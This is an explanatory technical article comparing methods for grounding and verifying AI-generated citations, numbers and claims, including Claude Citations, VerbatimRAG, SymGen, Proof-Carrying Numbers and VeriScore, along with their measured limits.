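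Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature raised recall by up to 15 per cent compared with most systems that developers had built themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10 per cent to zero. That figure combines invented sources with formatting errors, and the design should eliminate invented sources anyway. Neither figure measures how often the cited passages support Claude's claims.

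### Citations for structured data

The limits matter more when a program will read the output than when a person will. A company might want to extract the price and end date from thousands of contracts and store each value with its source. Claude has a separate feature that makes it reply in a fixed data format called JSON, with every required field present. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the API rejects requests that combine this feature with Citations, because citations have to be placed between pieces of text, which the fixed format doesn't allow.

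Asking for JSON in the prompt instead is riskier. The API accepts the request, but the response may contain few or no citations, so a developer who doesn't check for them could miss the problem.

Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "sky_color: blue", and having the developer's code assemble the lines into a record. The code must check that every field has a value and at least one citation, since the API guarantees neither. This check is easy to write because the code already has the list of fields, whereas ordinary prose has no list of expected claims to check against.

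### Tags from a closed list

Scholarly search tools can use a simpler pointer that identifies a paper but not a place within it. Tay describes the usual design, in which the tool searches an index of papers and labels the results [R1], [R2] and so on. The model drafts an answer with a tag after each claim, and a script checks that every tag matches a result. If they all do, code replaces the tags with full references and links. If any tag doesn't, the model has to write the answer again.

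This check rejects citations to papers that don't exist and to real papers that the search didn't return. It can't catch a claim with no tag or one that misstates a retrieved paper. The model may also write [R1] after a claim that came from [R2], and the script will pass it because both tags are on the list.

The 100 references in Tay's test came from two such tools, 50 from Consensus and 50 from Undermind. The checker flagged seven as especially suspicious, two from Consensus and five from Undermind, but all seven were real works. Fourteen of the other 93 had small errors, mostly in the year or journal name.

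Tay calls the test small and informal, and finding no invented references among 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The design is stronger evidence that the tool doesn't invent references, because a correctly written script will reject every tag that isn't on the list. But the script can't catch an invented paper that is already in the index. If a database has picked one up from other papers' reference lists, as Google Scholar has, the tool can retrieve, label and cite it.

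Some software applies the rule while the model is writing. With citeformer's *Verification*, an open-source package, the model cannot produce a number outside the list of sources. This avoids retries, but it may also hide a warning sign. If a model writes [7] when only five sources exist, a script that runs afterwards will catch the error. A model that can't write [7] may instead cite [3], a real source that has nothing to do with the claim.

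citeformer therefore adds a second model that estimates whether the cited source supports each sentence. It also looks for uncited sentences that one of the sources would support and flags them as possibly missing a citation. Both checks depend on a model's score, so they can be wrong in ways that the check on numbers can't.

### VerbatimRAG, which shows only quotations

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, searches a collection of documents, selects the relevant passages and shows the user only those. No model writes the answer, so it contains no unsupported sentences from a model.

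*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) uses VerbatimRAG to search more than 114,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language technology. The software converts each PDF to text and splits it along section boundaries into passages of 500 to 5,000 characters. For each query, it retrieves a few passages, and an extractor picks out the useful parts.

A language model can act as the extractor by writing out the relevant text, but the wording is safe only if code confirms that it appears in the passage. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 150 million parameters, that scores each fragment of the passage for relevance instead of writing text. Software then copies the fragments that score above a threshold. They trained this model on about 21,000 pairs of query and passage in which Qwen 3.6 35B, an open language model, had marked the relevant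 text.

To test the extractors, the researchers took 20 search queries written by a language model and retrieved five passages for each. They read the 100 passages and marked the text that best answered the query, but found nothing relevant in 53 of them. The table compares the words each extractor chose with the words the researchers marked. Precision is the share of the chosen words that were marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the extractor chose.

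| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, standard prompt | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt asking for paragraphs | 39.4% | 57.4% | 46.7% |
| Mistral Small, prompt asking for paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small model did better mainly because it more often returned nothing. It extracted no text from 60 passages, while Mistral Small with the paragraph prompt extracted none from 35. Since 53 passages were irrelevant, Mistral must have extracted text from at least 18 of them, and the small model must have skipped at least seven relevant passages.

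The small model's lead over GLM-5 is less secure than the table suggests, because its threshold of 0.2 was the one that gave the best F1 on these same 100 pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 49.3 per cent, less than a point above GLM-5's. The test also had only 20 queries and included none of the leading commercial models. Still, the result is useful, because the small model matched much larger ones at this task and can run cheaply on an ordinary processor.

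### Is it "hallucination-free"?

Recski and colleagues call their system "hallucination-free". This is true of the wording when the small model does the extracting, because software copies every word. But in their introduction they also count irrelevant output as hallucination, and by that definition the claim is false. About a third of the words the small model extracted were ones the researchers had not marked, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked.

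One query was for the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding part of a dataset) in work on detecting hate speech. One of the results was a passage that gave many statistics about a hate-speech dataset but didn't mention downsampling. The small model correctly extracted nothing from it. Four of the other extractors selected text, including text about the sizes of the datasets. A reader could easily mistake one of those figures for the answer, and the exact quotation would make it look more reliable.

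The search can also fail before extraction begins. A language model had based another query on a 1991 paper about parsing, but the search returned five passages from other papers. The researchers judged two of them relevant, so a user would have received accurate quotations without learning that a better source existed.

However, people can reasonably disagree about how much of a passage answers a query, so an F1 of 53.6 per cent does not mean that the system is wrong nearly half the time. The researchers marked 92 characters of one 4,700-character passage, but about three quarters of another. An extractor that adds a sentence of context loses precision, even if the reader would welcome the addition. The researchers couldn't measure how well annotators agreed, so there is no human score to compare with the models'.

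### Line numbers in clinical guidelines

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model selects different text when it points to lines instead of copying them. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model, 96 questions about a London hospital's acute-care guidelines. In one version, the model copied out the relevant sentences. In another, it listed line numbers, and software fetched the lines.

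When the model gave line numbers, the answers contained 94 per cent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83 per cent when it copied the text itself. But the answers averaged 109 words instead of 45, and the share of their words that appeared in the reference answers fell from 79 to 54 per cent. This is probably partly because the software returns whole lines, while a model that writes out its own quotation can trim it.

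The test also favoured line numbers, because the researchers had built the reference answers by selecting lines from the guidelines. On a second set of guidelines, where clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words, the gain in recall was only about four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Three of the researchers, working as clinical reviewers, then rated the line-number answers to the 96 questions. They found no major omissions but found minor ones in 8 per cent of answers. They judged 62.5 per cent just right, while 29 per cent contained unnecessary material. Four answers were irrelevant, although every word in them came from the guideline. A method that asked the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences gave shorter answers, but 17 per cent of them had major omissions.

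In medicine, an answer with too much text is usually safer than one that omits a drug warning. But this tradeoff gets worse as documents get longer. On national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 441 words when it gave line numbers and 69 when it copied the text. A doctor in a hurry may overlook the warning in a 441-word answer.

### Synthesis and missing context

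A system that shows only quotations can't draw a conclusion from them. If someone asks whether Maravia's economy is growing faster, VerbatimRAG can return both growth figures but can't combine them into an answer. Claude can write that answer and cite both figures, but a judge then has to check whether the figures support it, as with any synthesis.

Exact copying can also cut a passage off from the text that explains it. The passage Claude cited for Willison begins, "I’m relieved that this has changed completely", but what "this" refers to comes before the copied text. Larger blocks provide more context but make the reader search more for the part that matters. Yeung chose paragraphs because a whole page would often be too much to read, and wanted each passage to begin and end at a logical point so that users would not see confusing, cut-off pieces. A better compromise may be to highlight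 the cited sentence within its paragraph.

### Errors in the converted text

A verbatim quotation from a PDF matches the text that software extracted from the file, which may differ from the printed page. The converter that Recski and colleagues used replaces figures and some formulas with a placeholder, so it loses any result that appears only in a chart. When a figure was relevant, their annotators had to mark its caption instead. Claude's citations also can't point to images or to scanned pages without extractable text.

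A conversion error that changes the meaning is more dangerous than missing text. If the converter drops a minus sign or moves a number into the next column of a table, the software will copy the error into the quotation, and any check against the converted text will pass. A reader or program can catch the error only by checking the original page, so an interface that shows an image of that page beside the quotation is safer than one that shows only the text.

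### Limits on the length of quotations

Chatbots may also restrict how much text they reproduce, probably in part to avoid infringing copyright. Commenters on Raemon's proposal reported that Claude's chat interface had a rule against quoting 15 words or more. In September 2025, the developer documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* listed a limit of 150 characters, or roughly 25 words, for text cited from a web page.

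That is enough for a date or a single figure, but often not for a claim with its qualifications. The passage in Willison's example has 243 characters. Its first 150 would include the 18 organisations and the leaderboard's name but leave out the comparison with GPT-4, which is the point of the claim.

Pointers partly avoid such limits, because the model could send only a passage's position instead of quoting it. Software on the reader's computer could then fetch the passage from a copy the reader has the right to open, such as a subscriber's copy of a journal article. That copy would have to be identical to the model's, though, since one extra sentence near the top would shift every position after it.

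## SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers: tying figures to database records

A pointer to a database field gives a program more usable information than a pointer to a passage of text, because the field's labels identify what the number measures, which country or company it describes and which period it covers. SymGen, from researchers at MIT, uses such pointers so that the model doesn't have to write figures itself. Proof-Carrying Numbers, from the World Bank, lets the model write the figure, but software compares it with the database record before the reader sees it.

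### Field names in place of figures

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, give a model some data and prompt it to write the name of a field, in double curly brackets, wherever it would otherwise state a value. An ordinary template program then fills in the values. Suppose the data on Maravia are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
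| country | Maravia |
| growth_2024 | 1.9 |
| growth_2025 | 2.4 |
| growth_2025_q4 | 3.1 |

The model might write:

`The economy of {{ country }} grew by {{ growth_2025 }} per cent in 2025, up from {{ growth_2024 }} per cent in 2024.`

The reader sees "The economy of Maravia grew by 2.4 per cent in 2025, up from 1.9 per cent in 2024." Hovering over "2.4" shows the field's name and highlights its cell in the table. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined" where the model might otherwise have made up a number.

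The brackets can also hold arithmetic. For example, `{{ growth_2025 - growth_2024 }}` would print 0.5. In one of the paper's basketball examples, the model adds a team's points from two quarters to get the half-time score.

This rules out copying errors, but the model can still pick the wrong field, such as growth_2025_q4. Three of the researchers judged every reference in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 99.5 per cent.

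The SymGen paper also tested adding the links afterwards, with a program that searched the finished text for values from the table. Only 35 to 46 per cent of those links were right, because the same small numbers recur throughout a basketball table and a 7 could match several players' rebounds. Links should be recorded while the model is writing, because the information about which 7 is meant is available only then.

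### What the brackets do to the writing

Writing in field names made the text worse on some tasks. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured quality mainly with BLEU, which scores a text's overlap with a human-approved reference from 0 to 100. With field names, GPT-4's score fell from 9.1 to 7.0 on basketball summaries but rose from 32.4 to 36.8 on short biographies of fictional people. Having GPT-4 write ordinary prose first and then convert it raised the basketball score to 8.3, at about twice the cost. BLEU is a crude measure, and a reader might not notice differences of this size.

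Using field names more clearly worsened the answers when the model had to compare figures. Given 32 questions about companies' finances and no worked examples, GPT-3.5 answered 30 acceptably in plain prose but only 21 with field names. In some of the failures, it listed the right fields and then named the wrong company as the highest, probably because it hadn't written out the values it was comparing. GPT-4 dropped only from 30 to 28.

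### Faster checking, but no more errors found

The researchers then recruited 60 people online to check summaries of basketball games against the statistics. Each person checked four summaries, two with SymGen's links and two without. Each summary had an even chance of containing a planted error, and people earned a bonus for right answers. They took 1.98 minutes on average with the links and 2.50 without, about 20 per cent less time, but they were no better at finding errors.

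That is a little surprising, because the links exposed the errors. The researchers had planted each error by swapping a field for another whose value differed by at most two units. In a practice example that participants saw before they started, the text gave the basketball player Stephen Curry 38 points, but hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. However, participants also had the full table beside the text, so they could find the same errors without the links. The links mainly saved them from searching the table, and might save more searching with a long financial report than with one game's statistics.

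People also felt slightly more confident with the links (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 without them), though they checked no more accurately. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* warns that a model could cite the wrong variable without the human checker noticing.

### DataGemma and the problem of finding the record

SymGen needs someone to supply the right table first. Google's DataGemma project also tried to find the figures. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project connected language models to Data Commons, a free collection of more than 250 billion public data points from census bureaus, UN agencies and similar bodies.

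Gemma, a small open model, was trained to write a plain-language question beside each statistic it stated. Software turned the question into a query to the Data Commons database and displayed the answer next to the model's own number. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was right about 58 per cent of the time, while the model's own figure was right 5 to 17 per cent of the time. In roughly three cases in ten, both were wrong. A reader who sees two different numbers knows there is a problem but can't tell which number, if either, to believe.

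Most of the wrong figures from Data Commons were real statistics that answered a slightly different question, often because the database lacked the exact statistic needed. Most questions got no answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23 to 24 per cent were answered, but their counts give 46 per cent for the smaller model (366 of 793) and 28 per cent for the larger (114 of 407).

The team also tried fetching whole tables and giving them to Gemini 1.5 Pro before it answered. About 99 per cent of the figures in its answers then matched the tables, but only 72 to 76 per cent of its conclusions were accurate. Some answers left a country out of a top five, and one inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals. These models are now old, and Google's *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* describes a newer setup in which an AI agent can call Data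 Commons tools while it works. The agent still has to choose the right data series.

### The claim record and the tagged number

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) focuses on the last step, between retrieving a figure and displaying it. A model can retrieve the right number and still print a different one. In Solatorio's example, the World Bank put the Philippine economy's growth in 2024 at 5.7 per cent, but a model might give it as 6.

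Under the protocol, the database returns each value as a claim record with its own ID:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim ID | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | PHL (the Philippines) |
| Time | 2024 |
| Value | 5.7 |
| Unit | % |
| Metadata | Details such as the dataset version |

The model writes its answer in prose and puts a tag around each number it takes from the data, as in `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`. The tag can also name a matching rule. Before the answer reaches the screen, a program called the verifier finds the record with that ID and compares its value with the tagged number.

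In Proof-Carrying Numbers, the model writes the number itself, so it can write "about 6 per cent" or "5.7 thousand" when the record has more digits or uses a different scale. SymGen would print the stored value unless the model also wrote formatting instructions. The World Bank therefore needs rules for how far a number may differ from its record.

### Four matching rules

Let v be the number in the text, converted to the record's unit, and r the recorded value. Let m be the margin that the tolerance rule allows, which is the larger of a fixed amount δ and a proportion ρ of the recorded value:

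m = max(δ, ρ × |r|)

| Rule | A number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = r | "5.7" for 5.7 |
| Rounded to d decimals | round(v, d) = round(r, d) | "6" for 5.7, with d = 0 |
| Alias | v × s = r, for a scale s on an approved list | "5.7 thousand" for 5,700, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | r − m ≤ v ≤ r + m, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 6" for 5.7, with ρ = 10% |

In the last example, m is 0.57, so anything from 5.13 to 6.27 passes, but only with the qualifying word.

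A policy lists the rules an application allows, and a number passes if it satisfies any one of them. Rules can't be combined, so some ordinary phrasing fails. The paper's sample prompt gives the Philippines' GDP in 2020 as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars. Most people would write "362 billion dollars", but 362 times a billion isn't exactly the recorded value, so the figure fails both the alias rule and the rule for rounding to the nearest dollar. It would pass with "about" in front, or if the policy allowed rounding to the nearest billion.

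Solatorio suggests that data providers publish rules alongside their data for how closely a quoted figure must match. A drug dose would need an exact match, while a statistics office that publishes growth to one decimal could allow rounding to one decimal.

### Verified, Bare and Flagged

The verifier labels a number Verified if its tag leads to a record and the values match under the policy, Flagged if it has a tag but fails the check, and Bare if it has no tag. On screen, verified numbers get a check mark and source details, flagged numbers get a warning, and bare numbers get no mark.

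The display software assigns these marks because a mark from the model wouldn't show that a figure had been checked. A language model generates a tick as it does any other character, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it could print one after an invented figure as easily as after a real one. Instructions don't solve this. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a developer can tell a model to use only the data provided, but nothing forces it to comply.

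The paper proves that a model can't change a number's status by writing "verified" or a tick in its text, because the verifier uses only the record and the number. The proof covers only the status that the software stores. A reader may still mistake a tick that the model typed after a bare number for the verifier's mark, so the interface should strip such characters or use a badge that plain text can't imitate.

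### Soundness, fail-closed display and monotonicity

Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol. The proofs are short, because each property follows directly from the way the verifier works.

Soundness means that every verified number matches a record under the policy. This holds because the verifier adds the mark only after it has found the record and the comparison has succeeded. The guarantee covers only the match with the database, so a faithful copy still gets the mark if the World Bank's own figure is wrong or a later revision has replaced it. The protocol can add digital signatures to show that nobody has altered a record since its provider issued it, but a signed record can still be wrong.

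The display is fail-closed because every number starts out unverified and stays that way if its tag is missing, its ID points to no record or the comparison fails. An error in the model's output can therefore leave a correct number without a tick, but it can't put a tick on a number that matches no record.

Monotonicity means that loosening a policy never removes a tick, because the looser policy still allows every rule that the stricter one did, so any number that passed before still passes. A developer loses this property by replacing one rule with another. Suppose the record is 5.46 and the model writes 5.5. Rounded to one decimal, both are 5.5, so the number passes. If the developer switches to rounding to whole numbers, 5.46 becomes 5 and 5.5 becomes 6, so the number fails even though the new rule seems more lenient. To loosen the policy safely, the developer has to keep the old rule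 and add the new one.

### How 6.4 can match 5.7

The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers, the recorded 5.7 and a claimed 6.4 both become 6, so a model could write that the Philippine economy grew by 6.4 per cent and get a tick. The same rule would flag 5.4, which is closer to 5.7, because it rounds to 5.

A stricter version would round only the record, to as many decimals as the text displays:

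v = round(r, decimals shown in the text)

"6" would pass, because 5.7 rounds to 6. "6.4" would fail, because it has one decimal and the record to one decimal is 5.7. "6.0" would also fail, rightly, because it implies a precision that the true figure contradicts. The verifier has to read the characters in the text, because "6" and "6.0" are the same number once a program has converted them. An application could also set a minimum number of decimals if "6" is too coarse for its readers.

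This version would prevent a false alarm in Solatorio's demonstration. A chatbot gave the growth rate as 5.69 per cent, correctly rounded from the 5.69201612823412 in the record, but the software put a warning beside it because the policy required an exact match.

### The right number in the wrong sentence

The verifier does not check what a sentence claims about a number. Suppose the model writes, "Philippine exports grew by 5.7 per cent in 2024", and tags the number with the record for GDP growth, which has the same value. The number passes under every policy that includes the exact rule, and it would also pass in "The Philippine economy shrank by 5.7 per cent". The record has fields for the indicator, the country and the year, but all four rules compare only the values.

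Current models make this kind of mistake. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 540 questions using US company filings. For each number in the answers, fixed code checked whether the digits matched the cited source, and separately whether the number had the meaning the answer gave it.

| Model | Digits correct | Meaning correct | Correct digits, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
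| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

In one test question, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which the filings list as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. If the model had tagged 256 with that firm's record, the World Bank's verifier would have given it a tick. Group totals were the hardest questions in the test, and fewer than half the numbers in the answers had the right meaning, though only nine groups had usable data.

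Zhu and colleagues record five things about each number: its entity, concept, period, unit and scope (for example, whether a holding belongs to one firm or a group). The World Bank's record already has the first four. A scope field would help with the Point72 error only if the verifier also compared the fields with the sentence, which is difficult. The NumTrace code infers a number's intended meaning partly from the question, with the help of reference answers that a live chatbot wouldn't have. The code also makes mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in it, the share of Claude's numbers judged to have the correct meaning rose from 70.8 to 93.8 per cent, with no change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample, and the results suggest that about a fifth of the remaining failures on meaning were false alarms.

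Fixed code can check more if the tag encloses a whole phrase, such as "GDP growth of 5.7 per cent in 2024". The verifier could then require the phrase to include the year and an approved name for the indicator. The sentence about exports would fail because it contains no such name. So would "the economy expanded by 5.7 per cent", unless that wording were on the approved list. The safest option is for software to write the label from the record, as in "GDP growth, Philippines, 2024: 5.7%". This is stiff in prose but suits a table or a dashboard.

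### Numbers without tags

The verifier can check only the numbers the model tags. Solatorio says early experiments with prompts and light training gave "reasonable recall" but reports no figures. If an answer contains ten statistics and the model tags six, the other four appear with no mark, whether they are right or wrong.

A missing mark is a weak warning. Most answers contain numbers that no database would hold, such as the "three" in "three reasons", so readers will get used to seeing unmarked numbers and may stop noticing them. An interface could grey out every untagged figure, since a program can easily find digits, but the program would have more trouble finding quantities written in words, such as "doubled" or "a third of households".

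Software could try to add the missing tags by looking for a record with the same value, but that method picked the right field less than half the time in the SymGen tests. It would work better for a figure with 14 decimals, which is probably unique, than for 5.7, which must be the growth rate of many countries in many years.

Solatorio also suggests constrained decoding, which could stop the model from writing digits outside a tag. Every number written in digits would then have a record attached, but the record might be unrelated, as can happen with citeformer's source numbers. Here, though, the verifier would flag the number if it differed from the value in the record, giving the reader a warning that an untagged number would not.

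### Ratios, differences and other derived figures

The protocol doesn't yet cover the many useful figures that have to be calculated and so aren't in any database. If a model subtracts one growth rate from another, the result has no record to match, so it can be bare at best. Solatorio proposes extending the protocol by having the verifier repeat the calculation.

To check a calculated number, the verifier would need its inputs and formula. Suppose the database has Maravia's growth as 2.44 per cent in 2025 and 1.86 per cent in 2024. The record for the difference would contain the IDs of both values and the formula a − b, and the verifier would calculate 0.58 and accept "0.6 percentage points". A reader who sees the rounded rates, 2.4 and 1.9, would expect 0.5 and might suspect an error. Displaying the calculation would show that the discrepancy comes from rounding.

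*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) takes this further. In one of its examples, the question is how many more executions one tribunal carried out than another, counting both those in person and those in effigy. The model asks a tool for four sums from the table, two for Córdoba (a₁ and a₂) and two for Valencia (b₁ and b₂). A proof checker then confirms that

answer = (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂)

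The tool vouches for each sum and the proof checker for the arithmetic, so the model can't slip in a number of its own.

SymGen already lets a model write formulas, and its failures suggest that the remaining errors will be in those formulas. In one example, the model needlessly added 1 to a value and the software printed the wrong total, but a reader could see the "+1" in the template. Zhu and colleagues found many similar errors. Among the numbers with correct digits but the wrong meaning, 43 to 52 per cent, depending on the model, were calculated correctly but from the wrong inputs or with the wrong operation, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the error.

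Developers can avoid some of this by having the database do the calculation. The server in the World Bank's *Data360 MCP* supplies the bank's statistics to AI agents and can rank countries, compare them and summarise trends. If the server gave each of these results a claim ID, a ranking could be checked like any other value. The ready-made software in the World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses* handles plain data requests, but developers have to write their own code for results in other forms.

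### In use, but without published results

World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* describes Data360 Chat, a working product that uses the protocol to label the numbers in its answers to questions about development statistics. The labels are optional, and the software is open source, so other organisations can connect it to their own data.

Neither Solatorio's paper nor the chatbot's documentation includes measurements of how well the protocol works. It would be useful and easy to count, from the chatbot's replies, how many statistics the models leave untagged, how many tagged ones fail, and how many of those failures are false alarms like the 5.69. Finding out whether readers make fewer mistakes with the marks would take a study like SymGen's.

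A tick shows only that the number matches a record, but the documentation introduces the labels under the heading "See which numbers you can trust" and says users no longer have to guess whether a statistic is real. Solatorio warns that users may take a tick to cover the whole answer. The SymGen study gives some reason to worry about this, since confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. A label such as "matches GDP growth, Philippines, 2024" would be more honest than "verified" and would give the reader something to compare with the sentence.

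A tick does not cover the wording around a number, as the 5.69 demonstration shows. The chatbot wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69 per cent, although the figure was not labelled as a projection in the record it had received. Under a policy that allowed two decimals, the number would have been ticked, and a reader could easily have taken it for a verified forecast.

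## VeriScore and SourceCheckup: checking ordinary prose claim by claim

Most chatbot answers are ordinary prose, perhaps with a few links, and have no claim IDs or field names. A checker has to work out afterwards which claims the text makes and what evidence belongs to each. Automatic fact-checkers usually work in three steps: a language model splits the text into short claims, software gathers evidence for each one, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it.

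VeriScore, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, searches the web for evidence, while SourceCheckup, from Stanford University, checks an answer against the sources it cites. Both teams tested models that developers have since replaced, but their difficulties came mostly from the prose being checked, and newer checkers still face them.

### What VeriScore counts as a claim

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tries to fix a fault in two earlier methods, FActScore and SAFE, which treated everything in a text as checkable. For example, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims, and a model could lose marks for them if a search found no evidence.

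VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state with all the details (such as time and place) needed to identify what they refer to. An event is a change, such as the founding of Nvidia in California in 1993. The paper's example of a state is "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA." Westborough is in Worcester County but not in the city of Worcester, so without the word "County," a strict judge could mark the sentence false.

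The method works like this:

1. Code splits the answer into sentences and marks one at a time. The extraction model also sees the user's question, up to three sentences before the marked one and one after it.
2. The model lists the verifiable claims in the marked sentence, with names in place of pronouns. It skips opinions, advice, hypotheticals, stories and personal experiences. If nothing is left, it writes "No verifiable claim."
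3. Software searches Google for each claim and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short excerpt.
4. A second model labels the claim "supported" if the results back every part of it and contradict none. Otherwise the label is "unsupported".

Fixed code splits the text into sentences, sends the search request and does the final arithmetic. But Google may return different results next week, so the same claim can get a different verdict.

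Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The number of claims VeriScore extracts also varies sensibly with the kind of text. It found 2.31 claims per sentence when models continued passages from recent non-fiction books, and 0.03 when they wrote short stories.

### A date, an opinion, a cause and a forecast

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Maravia:

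"Maravia joined the customs union on 1 March 2019. It was the best decision the government ever made. Membership caused exports to double by 2023. They will double again by 2030."

| Sentence | What the extractor should return | What a search could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "Maravia joined the customs union on 1 March 2019." | All of it |
| Opinion | "No verifiable claim." | Nothing |
| Cause | "Maravia's membership of the customs union caused its exports to double by 2023." | Whether exports doubled, but probably not why |
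| Forecast | Unclear | Nothing until 2030 |

The extractor could split the third sentence and return "Maravia's exports doubled by 2023" as a separate claim. Trade statistics would show whether that is true, but not what caused the increase. Song and colleagues met the same problem with the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. If a page states the connection, the judge may accept it even if the page's argument is weak.

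The forecast is hard to classify because VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals but don't mention predictions. If the chatbot had written "The central bank expects exports to double again by 2030", the claim would have been about what the bank had published, which anyone could look up today.

These choices affect the score. Suppose the search confirms only the date and the doubling. If the extractor returns the date, the cause and the forecast as three claims, the evidence supports one of the three. If it drops the forecast and splits the cause into two claims, the evidence supports two of the three, although the chatbot's text is the same.

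### A score that favours long answers

To score an answer, let C be the number of claims extracted from it and S the number of those claims that the evidence supports. Let K be the median number of claims per answer, across all tested models, for that type of question.

precision: P = S / C

recall: R = min(S / K, 1)

score: F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Recall is there to penalise a model that states two safe facts and stops. A model's VeriScore is its average over all its answers.

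For questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection also used to test GopherCite, K is 21. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 15/21, or 0.71, so it scores 0.73. An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60 but full recall, so it scores 0.75. The second answer scores slightly higher even though it has 16 unsupported claims and the first has 5.

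Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 out of 100. A later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5, a drop they attribute to the shorter answers.

The VeriScore paper tested 16 models on six types of text. GPT-4o had the highest average score (66.5), the best open model was Mixtral-8x22B (58.5), and the small Gemma-2B came last (27.4). The ranking depended on the type of text. GPT-4o beat Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on biographies, 56.7 to 30.0, but lost to it on requests that people had made to ChatGPT, 51.5 to 54.8. The FActScore paper had tested only biographies, and biography scores alone would have been a poor guide to how these models handled everyday requests.

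### Unsupported claims are seldom proven false

Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims using the same kind of search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". Only 6 per cent of the unsupported claims in this sample conflicted with the evidence, so a VeriScore of 60 does not mean that 40 per cent of a model's claims are wrong.

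Reading whole pages instead of excerpts would probably settle few of the inconclusive cases. The researchers tried it on 15 of them and confirmed one. Two others were too vague to check. For the remaining 12, the researchers searched further and found only a weak contradiction of one.

Some of these claims need an expert to check them, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A historian might know where to look, but a search for the sentence found no page that mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers.

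### How splitting changes a claim

Extraction can also change a claim's meaning by dropping its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. An extractor might return "John Smith supports government regulations." If Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, a checker could find evidence of that and call the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

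A missing detail can also lead the checker to approve a claim for the wrong reason. If a sentence calls someone named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, an extractor might keep only "Miller has been described as an architect." A page about a John Miller who designs buildings would then support that claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research compared their own extractor, Claimify, with VeriScore, SAFE and a method called DnD. All four used GPT-4o to extract claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot.

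| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD found nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore in the same answers, so "80 per cent of claims supported" means little unless we know which tool extracted the claims. VeriScore almost never distorts a sentence or returns an opinion, but it misses 44 per cent of the checkable details. Those details never reach the judge, and readers can't tell from the final score that they are missing.

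To measure lost context, the researchers had a model rewrite each claim with all its context restored. They then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13 per cent of claims, depending on the extractor. Some of these changes may be noise from the search or the judge. For another 8 to 10 per cent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one, as in the Miller example.

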